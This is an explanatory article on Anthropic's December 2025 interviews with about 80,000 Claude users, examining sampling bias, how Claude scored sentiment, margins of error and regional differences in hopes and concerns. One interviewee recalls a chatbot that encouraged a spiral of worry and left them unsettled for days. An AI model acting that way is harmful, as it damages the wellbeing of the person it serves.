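# Country and language differences in Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users about AI

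## What did Anthropic ask, and who answered?

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, and found that 67% were positive about AI. Users in poorer regions, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, were more positive than users in richer ones, such as North America and Western Europe.

Anthropic published the results on 18 March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewees came from 159 countries and answered in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study (one that works from what people say in their own words) ever done; the biggest earlier ones it found had about 60,000 participants each. Anthropic had announced that each interview would take ten to fifteen minutes, so the 80,508 interviews would add up to roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours. They were conducted by Anthropic Interviewer, a version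 of Claude with instructions for holding a research interview. Claude then read each interview and scored the person's sentiment toward AI from 1 to 7, and 67% of interviewees scored 5 or more.

Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. It found them through crowdwork platforms, which pay people for small online tasks. It reported on the trial in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) on 4 December, the day it opened the interview to Claude's users.

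### Who could take part

For one week, a pop-up invitation could appear to people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, which are for individuals, if they had signed up at least two weeks earlier. Those terms, which Anthropic posted at the time, are a little narrower than its statement that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account. According to Anthropic's privacy notice for the December sessions, the interviewer did not run on Claude for Work, the version for businesses, or on the interface programmers use to build Claude into other software. So people who used Claude only through an employer's subscription never saw the invitation, and neither did people who had tried it once in the summer and not come back. The article has no figure for how many people saw the pop-up and closed it, so the response rate is unknown.

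### The interview

Anthropic describes the tool's work in three stages. In the planning stage, researchers decide what they want to learn, Claude drafts the questions and a strategy for asking them, and the researchers revise the draft. Claude then interviews each participant in the participant's own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, Claude looks for themes and revealing quotations across the transcripts, and researchers check and interpret what it finds.

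The December interview had four main questions and a closing one, in this order:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
3. Has AI ever taken a step toward that vision?
4. Might AI develop in ways that run contrary to your vision or your values?
5. Is there anything else that Anthropic should understand about chatbots and their role in your life or in society?

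Three interviewees posted their transcripts online, as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. The questions appear in the same order in all three, often with the same wording.

The conversations differ between the set questions because the interviewer follows up on each participant's answers. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, an app developer would use the magic wand to get help with research, planning and organising, because small tasks keep crowding out the part of the work that matters. The interviewer asks what that part looks like, and the developer says it is like conducting the orchestra without playing every instrument. When the interviewer asks why that role matters, the developer talks about taking care over how a thing is made and wanting AI as a collaborator, not a replacement. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual-effects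 artist with ADHD wants an assistant that remembers things without prompting. Later the artist describes losing small jobs to video generators and planning to leave the trade. The interviewer then asks a question that a fixed questionnaire could hardly have included, about how the wish for an assistant fits with those losses and the plan to leave.

These follow-ups also affect how Anthropic categorizes people's answers. Anthropic reports that many interviewees began with productivity and moved on to family or rest once the interviewer asked what the productivity was for. Someone who starts by talking about automating e-mail can therefore end up in the category for people who want more free time. This clearly helps in understanding that person, but it complicates comparisons between countries because the category depends partly on which follow-up the interviewer chose and how far it pressed,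 and both varied between conversations.

In the article, the third question is a yes-or-no question, and 81% of interviewees said yes. But in the three transcripts, the interviewer asks the person to describe a time when AI felt like a step toward the vision. Someone who had no such experience would have to reject the question's premise. Three English transcripts from technically minded people are limited evidence about interviews in 70 languages, but the wording is so similar in all three that it probably came from the script. If it did, the 81% is likely to be somewhat too high.

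The interview also asked about hopes before concerns, and Anthropic warns that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive. Fewer people may have answered the question about concerns as a result. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws on the study's appendix, reports that 97.6% of interviewees gave a substantive answer about hopes and 88.1% gave one about concerns, a difference of about 7,600 people. Some of them presumably had no worries to report, while others may have been tired by then. In discussing how often hopes and fears occur together, Anthropic says it filtered out people who did not answer the concerns question. Its article doesn't make clear whether the sentiment figures also exclude them.

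The interviewer is also too warm. It calls answers thoughtful and thanks people at length for their honesty. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its earlier trial that participants knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed what they were willing to say. In the December study, the interviewer was also the product that all the interviewees used. The visual-effects artist still used the closing question to ask Anthropic's staff whose work they consider redundant and why theirs is different, but someone with milder doubts might well have kept them back.

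In the three transcripts, the interviewer never asks how the person feels about AI overall, so the sentiment score is Claude's inference from a conversation about other things. The interviewer also doesn't ask for age, income, occupation or country. Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), explains that Claude inferred occupations from what people happened to mention, and that these inferences could be wrong. Country probably came from account information, which Anthropic told participants it might combine with their answers in anonymised form. If so, a Brazilian living in Lisbon would be counted under Portugal.

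### Where the interviewees were

Anthropic rounds the number of interviewees in each region to the nearest thousand, so the percentages here of all 80,508 interviewees are approximate.

| Region | Interviewees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| North America | about 23,000 | 29% |
| Western Europe | about 15,000 | 19% |
| East Asia | about 10,000 | 12% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | about 9,000 | 11% |
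| Latin America and the Caribbean | about 8,000 | 10% |
| South Asia | about 5,000 | 6% |
| Southeast Asia | about 3,000 | 4% |
| Middle East | about 2,000 | 2% |
| Oceania | about 2,000 | 2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 2,000 | 2% |
| North Africa | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Central Asia | under 500 | under 1% |

North America and Western Europe account for 47% of the interviewees, and adding East Asia brings the share to 60%. Sub-Saharan Africa has more than three times the population of the United States and Canada combined, but only one interviewee for every eleven or twelve from North America. The 67% is an average over interviewees, so it reflects the richer regions far more than the poorer ones. Weighting regions by population would raise the average, because users in the poorer regions were more positive.

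Exact numbers for single countries are harder to find. The article's world map shows each country's number of interviewees by the size of a bubble. One exact count appears in the press, in Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*, which gives 3,219 for the United Kingdom, or 4% of the total. Most countries must have had far fewer. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2,000 interviewees across more than forty countries, an average of roughly forty or fifty each, though they were almost certainly not spread evenly. The article gives the total number of languages, 70, but no count for any single language.

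### Why volunteers cannot stand for a population

Self-selection can distort even a sample of 80,000, because people decide for themselves whether to be in it. Pollsters routinely describe whole countries with samples of one or two thousand, but they try to give every adult a chance of being included. In this study, an interviewee had to start using Claude on a personal account, keep using it, open it during the right week in December, accept the invitation and then stay for ten minutes or more. People who drop out at any of these steps are unlikely to think about AI in the same way as those who continue.

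A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a country has a million adults, half of them positive about AI and half negative, and a chatbot is used by 2% of the positive half and 0.5% of the negative half. It then has 10,000 positive users and 2,500 negative ones, so 80% of its users are positive. If the company asks them for interviews, and 10% of the positive users accept but only 5% of the negative ones do, it gets 1,000 positive interviewees and 125 negative ones, so 89% of its sample is positive. With the same rates in a country ten times as large, the company would get ten times as many interviewees, but 89% of them would still be positive.

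A second invented country also has a million adults, evenly split, but the chatbot there is an ordinary office tool, used by 10% of the positive half and 8% of the negative half. If people accept invitations at the same rates as in the first country, the sample will be 71% positive. The two samples differ by 18 points even though the two populations hold identical opinions, and an incautious reader could mistake that gap for a difference in opinion. Whether something similar explains the real gap between richer and poorer regions depends on who uses Claude in each.

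Becoming a regular user almost certainly favours people who like AI, and Anthropic describes the interviewees as active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, a report for the German news site heise, makes the same point but fairly adds that these people at least know from experience what they are talking about. Volunteering for an interview need not favour the product, since people with a grievance volunteer too, as the visual-effects artist did. The interviews are good evidence about Claude users who were willing to talk, but not about "people" or "Brazilians" in general. Anthropic's article originally stated that 67% of people around the world view AI positively, and the company corrected the sentence to "interviewees" a day after publication.

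Around the same time as the interviews, Anthropic ran a different kind of survey, the Anthropic Public Record. In November and December 2025, it polled 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and weighted their answers to US census benchmarks, so answers from groups with too few people in the sample counted for more. Anthropic could not weight the interviews in this way because their set questions did not cover age, income or education. Weighting also cannot make up for the adults who do not use Claude, because none of them are in the sample.

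## How does an interview become a sentiment score for a country?

Claude scored the interviews from 1 to 7, and Anthropic then calculated the percentage of each country's interviews that scored 5 or more. Anthropic's world map shows this positive share. For example, if 300 people in a country took part and 201 of their interviews scored 5 or more, the country's positive share is 67%.

Anthropic calls the 1-to-7 scale a Likert scale, the usual name for a set of graded answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People normally choose their own answers on a Likert scale, but in this study Claude chose for them.

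The interview with the app developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* would be hard to score. The developer had used Claude's coding tool to make an app work on car screens, and called this one of the most exciting moments of the project. But they also disliked tools that rewrite a user's prompt, objected to people who want AI to replace large parts of the economy, and remembered a chatbot that had encouraged a spiral of worry and left them in a bad state for days. One careful reader might give this interview a 6 and another a 3. In the text around the transcript, the developer says the study shows that nobody knows whether AI will turn out good or bad, and that they feel more or less the same way. That sounds like a 4, which would put the developer outside the positive share.

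A score also depends on what each number stands for, which Anthropic's article does not specify for sentiment. When Anthropic graded the same interviews for its April economics analysis, it used other scales from 1 to 7, with "no change" at 2 for productivity and at 4 for speed. Claude found no clear indication about productivity in 42% of the interviews. Some interviews must be just as unclear about sentiment, and Anthropic's article does not specify whether those got a 4 or no score.

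### What the cut at 5 hides

Here are three invented countries with ten interviews each.

| Country | Scores | Positive share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 4.7 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 5.2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40% | 4.4 |

In a hypothetical country A, seven users are mildly favourable to AI (a score of 5) and three are neutral (a 4). In country B, seven are enthusiastic and three strongly dislike AI. Anthropic's map would show A and B in the same colour, because 70% of users in each are positive. Country C is the same as A except that three of the mildly favourable users score a 4 instead of a 5. C is much more like A than B is, yet its positive share is only 40%. The positive share of any country with many lukewarm users is sensitive to where Claude draws the line between a 4 and a 5.

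A percentage is easier to read than an average, and it doesn't require assuming that the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 6 to 7. But Anthropic could have published more of the distribution. After its earlier trial, Anthropic asked participants to rate their satisfaction with the interview from 1 to 7, and reported that 97.6% chose 5 or more and 49.6% chose 7. Its article on the December interviews gives only the share at 5 or more, so readers can't tell whether a country's positive users are very positive or only mildly so.

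### One hope each, but any number of concerns

Claude also sorted the interviews by hopes and by concerns. It assigned each interviewee at most one hope, the thing they seemed to want most. The nine hopes add up to 99%, and the remaining 1% of people expressed none. An interviewee could have any number of concerns, and the average was 2.3, so the thirteen most common concerns add up to about 194%.

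Claude records only one hope per person, so the share for each hope depends on how many people want something else more. Suppose all 100 interviewees in a country want more free time, but 40 of them want to start a business even more. Claude would record 40% for entrepreneurship and 60% for time freedom. In another country where everyone also wants more free time but nobody wants to start a business, time freedom would get 100%. A low figure for a hope therefore shows that people put other hopes first, but not that they don't care about it.

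If interviewees in one country give longer answers, or the interviewer happens to press them harder, the percentages who raise concerns about unreliability, jobs and privacy can all go up without anyone being more worried. It therefore helps to look at how concerns rank within a country as well as at their percentages.

The percentages also depend on what Anthropic told Claude to look for. In the list of concerns, 27% of interviewees worried about unreliability. When Anthropic separately had Claude search whole interviews for people who had found, or expected, that AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%. For economic harm, the separate search gave the lower figure, with 18% discussing displacement compared with 22% who had a concern about jobs and the economy. Both sets of figures come from the same 80,508 people. Two countries' figures are comparable only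 if they come from the same classifier, and even then they are weak evidence of how common a worry is in absolute terms.

### "Negative" probably means "not positive"

On its regional chart, Anthropic plots what it calls the rate of negative sentiment and marks an average of 33%. Since 67% of interviewees were positive, the two figures add up to 100% and leave no one in the middle, even though the scale has a middle score of 4.

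The regional figures also fit the reading that "negative" covers everyone not counted as positive. Weighted by the rounded number of interviewees in each region, they average 33.0%, exactly the share left over if 67% are positive. Western Europe's "negative" figure is 35.6%, which would make its positive share 64.4%. Sim gives positive shares for four countries there: 63% for the United Kingdom, 64% for Germany, and 65% each for France and Ireland. If the region had a separate neutral group, its positive share would be below 64.4%, and these four countries' figures would be harder to explain.

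So either Claude hardly ever gave a 4, or Anthropic counted the 4s as negative. The second is much more likely. The interviewer asked everyone about their hopes and then their fears, and Anthropic's main finding is that the same person usually has both. Such interviews should produce many middle scores.

The published figures show only that at most 33% of users scored 1, 2 or 3, so they don't establish that a third of Claude's users are negative about AI. Similarly, a region with a high "negative" rate may have more hostile users than other regions, or it may just have more undecided ones.

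Anthropic's correction of 19 March 2026 narrowed "people" to "interviewees" and changed the claim from what they think to what they expressed in a conversation. It now says that 67% of "interviewees expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". "Net" is awkward here because pollsters often use it for the positive percentage minus the negative one, which would be 34. Anthropic means only that an interview scored above the middle of the scale. The correction left the word "negative" on the regional chart unchanged.

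### How much of a country's figure is luck

Even if Claude scored every interview perfectly, a country's positive share would vary by chance, because a different handful of users might have accepted the invitation. Statisticians usually express this sampling error as a margin on either side of the result. If someone could repeat the sampling many times, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share $p$ among $n$ interviewees,

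$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the United Kingdom, $p$ is 0.63 and $n$ is 3,219. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.37 gives 0.233, dividing by 3,219 gives 0.0000724, and the square root is 0.0085. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The British figure is therefore 63% plus or minus 1.7 points, or roughly 61% to 65%.

With 50 interviewees and the same 63%, each person accounts for two percentage points and the margin is about 13 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of interviewees, so halving it takes four times as many people.

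The British figure is 4 points below the overall average, more than chance would readily explain. But the 1-point gap between the United Kingdom and Germany is too small to show that British users are more sceptical than German ones. Even if Germany had as many interviewees as the United Kingdom, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points.

Anthropic reports that no country falls below 60%. This can hardly apply to all 159 countries, because a country with a single interviewee must score either 0% or 100%. Even if 67% of a country's users are positive, a sample of 50 will come out below 60% about one time in nine. Presumably the map leaves out countries with very few interviewees, but Anthropic doesn't give a minimum in the caption.

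The formula also assumes random sampling. At best, each country's interviewees can be treated as a random sample of the Claude users there who would agree to an interview.

### Errors that more interviews would not fix

Anthropic defends asking about hopes before concerns, but its defence applies to the overlap between hopes and fears, not to the positive share.

Emotional support is the clearest case of that overlap. 16% of people mentioned it as a benefit of AI, and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. Anthropic reports that 22% mentioned at least one, which means about 6% mentioned both. That is three times the roughly 2% expected if the two were unrelated. The interviewer may have created this overlap by asking people for a vision and then asking what might go against it.

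Anthropic answers that if the interview's structure caused the overlap, the overlap should be about equally strong for all five pairs of benefits and harms it examined. Instead, it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the chance level. Anthropic adds that people keen on emotional support worried more about getting it and becoming dependent than about being denied it, though they might have been expected to defend it. Hybrid Horizons reports from the appendix that the average correlation between benefit and harm was 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they speculated, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

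This is a decent defence of the overlap but doesn't support the positive share, because a cheerful start could have raised everyone's sentiment score and still left some pairs more tightly linked than others.

The order of the questions can distort comparisons between countries even though it was the same everywhere, because each country's score is the percentage of people at 5 or above. The order would matter less if countries were compared by average score. Suppose it added one point to every score in the three invented countries, up to the maximum of 7. Countries A and C would both rise to 100%, because all their 4s would become 5s. Country B would stay at 70%, because its critics would only move from 1 to 2. The same shift can therefore widen, close or reverse a gap between two countries, depending on how many people in each are just below 5.

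The interviewer's identity could also affect the answers. In the developer's transcript, the interviewer introduces itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic, and at the end it explains that the findings will help Anthropic build Claude. People who dislike criticising others to their face might soften their answers in that setting, and habits of courtesy differ between countries.

An AI interviewer may also make people more frank. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, had an AI interview 422 French voters about their political views a week before the 2024 legislative election. Voters who preferred the AI to a human often said this was because it did not judge them. I expect this to help most with embarrassing subjects, such as loneliness or an unpopular vote. It may help less with complaints about AI, because people would be making them to an AI.

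Finally, Claude graded the interviews. If it makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere, real gaps shrink. For example, if two countries are truly 75% and 65% positive, and Claude misgrades 15% of both the positive interviews and the others, it would report 67.5% and 60.5%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7. Error rates that differ between countries are worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. If two countries are both 70% positive, and Claude misses 5% of the positive interviews in one and 15% in the other, it would report 66.5% and 59.5%. A larger sample would only make that false gap look more certain. Error rates could easily differ between languages.

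### What checks exist

Anthropic's article gives no accuracy figure for the sentiment classifier and refers readers to its appendix for details of the method. *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a hostile flyingpenguin blog post about the April economics analysis, objects that Claude is marking its own maker's work and that nobody outside Anthropic reviewed the classifier or the scale. The complaint about review identifies a missing check but does not show that there was an error.

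Anthropic has tested a different sentiment classifier, and it published the results in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). That classifier ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model. Anthropic gave it 1,000 examples from each of three standard collections of texts whose correct labels were already available:

| Texts | Possible labels | Accuracy |
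|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | positive, negative | 92.4% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | positive, negative | 84.1% |
| TweetEval tweets | positive, neutral, negative | 67.6% |

The classifier was least accurate on tweets, the only collection with a neutral label, but tweets are also short and hard to read, and the best known system reached only 73.4% on them. For the December interviews, the distinction between neutral and positive matters most. On the two collections without a neutral label, Anthropic counted the classifier's neutral ratings as positive, the reverse of what it seems to have done on the regional chart.

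The tests apply only loosely to the December classifier. Anthropic had instructed the tested classifier to judge the tone of the language and ignore the subject, so a person who wrote peacefully about death would count as positive. The December classifier had to judge a person's attitude toward AI, which people can express in a flat or angry tone.

For other labels in the 2025 work, Anthropic compared Claude with three human raters, who practised on 11 conversations and then labelled 100 independently. Claude agreed with them 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user just wanted a piece of content written. Anthropic had set 80% agreement as satisfactory. That threshold is reasonable for describing broad patterns, but it allows disagreement on up to 20% of labels, which is larger than a country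 gap of a few points.

The evidence about AI as an interviewer is better. Geiecke and Jaravel asked trained sociologists to grade transcripts of AI-led interviews, and the sociologists judged them comparable to what an average human expert could achieve over text chat. They also had sociologists hold interviews online and face to face. A separate team graded those alongside the AI's, and the AI came close to the human experts. In a study that asked 466 Americans what gives life meaning, participants wrote 142% more words in AI-led interviews than in ordinary text boxes. The sample was chosen to match the population on age, income, politics, gender and ethnicity.

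Geiecke and Jaravel discuss a less favourable experiment by Cuevas and colleagues (2025), which compared an AI interviewer with a script that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. Participants liked the AI better, but their answers were no richer by several measures. By contrast, Chopra and Haaland (2024) used AI to interview people about why they did or did not own shares, and found that their answers helped predict their choices in a survey eight months later.

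These experiments support the claim that an AI can hold a useful interview, but none of them had a company's chatbot ask that company's customers about AI. Anthropic's trial comes closer, and 97% of its participants felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. However, their answers did not match Claude's usage records. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the records, the shares were 47% and 49%. The records came from a different set of people, and some people may have reworked Claude's output after closing the chat, but Anthropic also thinks people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

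Anthropic could easily test the sentiment score directly by asking people at the end of each interview to rate their own feelings about AI from 1 to 7, then comparing their answers with Claude's scores, country by country. It already gave participants in its trial a short survey of this kind, and in its April analysis it recommended using structured surveys to confirm what Claude had inferred.

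## How much does sentiment toward AI differ between regions and countries?

In all twelve regions, between 64% and 76% of interviewees were positive about AI, with the lowest share in Western Europe and the highest in Sub-Saharan Africa. The 11.4-percentage-point gap is much too large to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between people within any one region.

Anthropic published the regional figures as rates of "negative" sentiment. These rates almost certainly cover everyone who scored 4 or less, so subtracting each from 100 gives the positive share. The margins of error below use the same formula as the British example and Anthropic's rounded interviewee counts.

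| Region | Interviewees | "Negative" rate | Positive share | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | about 15,000 | 35.6% | 64.4% | 0.8 |
| Oceania | about 2,000 | 35.5% | 64.5% | 2.1 |
| North America | about 23,000 | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.6 |
| East Asia | about 10,000 | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.9 |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | about 9,000 | 34.0% | 66.0% | 1.0 |
| Central Asia | under 500 | 31.1% | 68.9% | over 4 |
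| South Asia | about 5,000 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 1.3 |
| North Africa | about 1,000 | 30.6% | 69.4% | 2.9 |
| Middle East | about 2,000 | 29.2% | 70.8% | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asia | about 3,000 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 1.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | about 8,000 | 26.3% | 73.7% | 1.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 2,000 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 1.9 |

Five regions are below the overall figure of 67% positive, and they differ by at most 1.6 points, the gap between Western Europe and Southern and Eastern Europe. The seven regions above it vary much more. When the interviewees in each group are pooled, about 65% were positive in the lower five regions and 72% in the higher seven. That 7-point gap measures the divide between richer and poorer regions better than the 11-point gap between the most and least positive regions.

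Saffron Huang, who led the research, said the regions "just divide so cleanly", according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. The division between groups is clearer than the order of regions within them. Oceania and Western Europe are effectively tied. If Central Asia had 400 interviewees, its margin of error would be about 4.5 points, so its true share could be as low as Western Europe's or almost as high as Latin America's.

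Anthropic also writes that lower- and middle-income countries are "reliably more positive than average". The regional figures mostly support this. South Asia, the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa are above the 67% average by more than their margins of error, while Central Asia and North Africa are above it by less than theirs. But region is a rough proxy for income. Southern and Eastern Europe, which includes middle-income countries, is slightly below average, and the Middle East, which includes some very rich countries, is above it. Testing the claim properly would require each country's positive share and number of interviewees.

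### Individual countries

The press has published figures for seven countries. Sim gives those for four countries in Western Europe. The news site AI Scroll, in its summary of Anthropic's study, repeats the German figure and adds figures for the United States, India and Brazil.

| Country | Positive share | Positive share of its region |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 63% | 64.4% |
| Germany | 64% | 64.4% |
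| France | 65% | 64.4% |
| Ireland | 65% | 64.4% |
| United States | 66% | 65.5% |
| India | 70% | 69.2% |
| Brazil | 71% | 73.7% |

AI Scroll doesn't say where on Anthropic's page it found its figures, so they are less certain than Sim's. They are plausible, though, because the American and Indian figures are within a point of the figures for their regions, as expected if those two countries supplied most of the interviewees there.

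Some countries probably supplied many more interviewees than others. In Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks where and how people use Claude, the United States has the largest share of global use at 21.6%, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. If the interviewees were spread in the same way, about 17,000 of them would be American, and the margin of error on the figure for American sentiment would be only 0.7 percentage points.

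Brazil is almost 3 points below the Latin American average of 73.7%, so the rest of the region must average more than that. If a third of the region's interviewees were Brazilian, the others would average about 75%.

The regional figures are the best guide to sentiment in Japan and South Korea (65.5%), Israel (70.8%) and Nigeria (75.8%). These are not national results, and a country can easily differ from its region by a few points, as Brazil shows, especially in a region as mixed as the Middle East.

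### The claim that no country is below 60%

According to Anthropic's map caption, sentiment is positive everywhere and "no country dips below 60%". This covers only countries with enough interviewees to appear on the map, and the minimum number is unpublished. ThePrint's *US-based Anthropic PBC conducts the largest-ever AI study* repeats the claim without mentioning the minimum.

This table shows how likely a country is to fall below 60% by chance if its true share is roughly that of Western Europe, the overall average or Sub-Saharan Africa.

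| Interviewees in the country | True share 64% | True share 67% | True share 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 250 |
| 100 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 17 | under 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 60 | under 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 35 | under 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 1,000 |

The small countries most likely to fall below 60% are therefore in Europe rather than Africa. If the map included twelve European countries with 100 interviewees each and a true share of 64%, the chance that all twelve would come out at 60% or more would be about one in ten.

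Either Anthropic was lucky or, more likely, it left out countries with fewer than a few hundred interviewees. That would be a sensible rule, but with a minimum of 300, most of the 159 countries would be missing from the map, which could show at most eight countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and at most one in Central Asia. "Everywhere" would then mean every country with a lot of Claude users. The claim that users were mostly positive in all of those countries is believable but much less sweeping.

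Even then, it would describe the sample better than the countries. A country with a true share of 63% needs about 1,000 interviewees to reduce the margin of error to 3 points and rule out a figure below 60%. The United Kingdom, with 3,219, has enough.

### How the gap can be both real and small

The margin of error on a gap between two regions is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, it is about 2 points. The gap of 11.4 points is more than five times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

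But knowing where an interviewee lives says very little about whether that person is positive. One way to measure this is to ask how much of the variance in sentiment lies between regions. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a positive interview counts as 1 and any other as 0, the mean is 0.67. The 67% who are positive are 0.33 away from it, and the other 33% are 0.67 away, so the total variance is

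$$0.67 \times 0.33^2 + 0.33 \times 0.67^2 \approx 0.221$$

The next step is to find how much variance would remain if people differed only by region. Give everyone their region's positive share in place of their own 1 or 0. A Latin American interviewee then gets 0.737, which is 0.067 above the mean, and squaring that gives 0.0045. There are about 8,000 such people, so Latin America adds about 36 to the sum. North America has almost three times as many interviewees but is only 0.015 from the mean, so it adds about 5. The sum over all regions is about 84, leaving out Central Asia, which is too small to matter. Dividing by 80,000 interviewees gives the variance between regions:

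$$\frac{\sum n_r\,(p_r - 0.67)^2}{\sum n_r} \approx \frac{84}{80{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of interviewees in a region and $p_r$ is its positive share. Before rounding, the result is 0.00105, and dividing it by 0.221 gives 0.0047. Region therefore accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in whether an interviewee was positive, and the rest is variation among people in the same region. Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa account for about three-fifths of that 0.5%, with only an eighth of the interviewees.

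If one interviewee is picked at random from Western Europe and another from Sub-Saharan Africa, there is a 57% chance that both are positive about AI or neither is, a 27% chance that only the African interviewee is positive, and a 16% chance that only the European is. Most interviewees in every region are positive, so that is the best guess for any interviewee, regardless of region.

The 0.5% figure doesn't depend much on North America and Western Europe having so many interviewees. With equal numbers from all twelve regions, it would be about 0.6%. Even a sample drawn half from Western Europe and half from Sub-Saharan Africa would give only about 1.5%.

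Errors in Claude's scoring could make the figure too low, because random mistakes make real gaps look smaller. If Claude misgraded 15% of interviews everywhere, the true figure would be about 1.1%, which is twice as high but still very small. Using the full 1-to-7 scores might also give a different answer.

The share of variance explained by region can also make a gap seem less important than it is. If two regions had equal numbers of interviewees, and half were positive in one and all in the other, region would explain only a third of the variance, despite a gap of 50 percentage points. At the rates actually observed, 1,000 interviewees from Sub-Saharan Africa would include 114 more positive ones than 1,000 from Western Europe. That difference matters to a company deciding how to present a product in each region, even though it is little help in predicting any one customer's view.

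The two results are compatible because the margin of error depends on how many people Anthropic interviewed, while the share of variance does not. With only 100 interviewees in each of the two regions, the margin on the same gap would have been almost 13 points, and the gap could have been due to chance. With 100 times as many interviewees as it had, Anthropic would have cut its margins to a tenth, but region would still account for 0.5% of the variance. Anthropic's actual sample is large enough to detect differences of no practical interest. For example, North America is 1.1 points more positive than Western Europe, which is just outside the margin of error but too small a difference to support a theory of transatlantic attitudes.

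### "Most optimistic" in the press

Press summaries mostly gave the direction of the gap between regions but not its size. Kirchner reports "significantly more optimism" in South America, Africa and parts of Asia than in Europe and the United States. That is correct if "significantly" means that the difference is larger than chance would produce, but most readers will take it to mean "much". The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog calls the regional variation "pronounced", whereas Anthropic's caption calls the range narrow.

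Some summaries misstate the regional differences in negative sentiment. AllMind AI's *Who's most optimistic about AI* puts it "10–12% lower" in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Asia than in Western Europe and North America. That should be percentage points, since Sub-Saharan Africa's rate is about a third lower than Western Europe's in relative terms. Even in points, the range is right only for Sub-Saharan Africa. Latin America's rate is 8 to 9 points lower, Southeast Asia's is 6 to 7 points lower, and East Asia's is the same as North America's.

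Sentiment toward AI is lower in the United Kingdom than in Germany, and at least one Latin American country must rank above Brazil, because the region's average is higher than Brazil's. AI Scroll's heading therefore incorrectly lists Brazil as the most optimistic country and Germany as the most cautious, probably because it compared only the four countries that the article mentions.

Even a correct ranking would need margins of error. Ilan Strauss, an economist who directs the AI Disclosures Project, praised the study but pointed out that it reported no confidence intervals. The country at the top of a list is quite likely to be one with a small sample and a high result by chance. If twenty countries had 100 interviewees each and the true share of optimistic users were 74% in all of them, the highest result would typically be about 82% and the lowest about 66% by chance alone.

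A general-population poll is a better guide to national opinion than any ranking of Claude users. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes one that Gallup ran in 37 countries.

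## Which hopes and concerns are stronger in which regions?

Interviewees in poorer regions were more likely to hope that AI would help them learn or start a business, while those in North America and Oceania more often wanted help organising their lives. East Asians wanted personal change and financial independence more often than others did. Users in North America and Oceania worried more than others about the lack of rules for AI, and Western Europeans worried more about surveillance. East Asians mentioned rules and surveillance least often.

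The regions differ in emphasis. Anthropic describes the wish to do better work as nearly universal, and unreliability, jobs and human autonomy are the top three concerns in virtually every region.

### What people hoped for

| Hope | What the person wants from AI | Worldwide share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | Taking over routine tasks so they can do more skilled work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | Guidance or support toward growth, health or emotional wellbeing | 13.7% |
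| Life management | Help with schedules, planning and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Income, wealth or an escape from money worries | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | Progress on disease, poverty, climate and similar problems | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | Help with starting and growing a business | 8.7% |
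| Learning and growth | A personal teacher | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | Help with making art, games, music, films or books | 5.6% |

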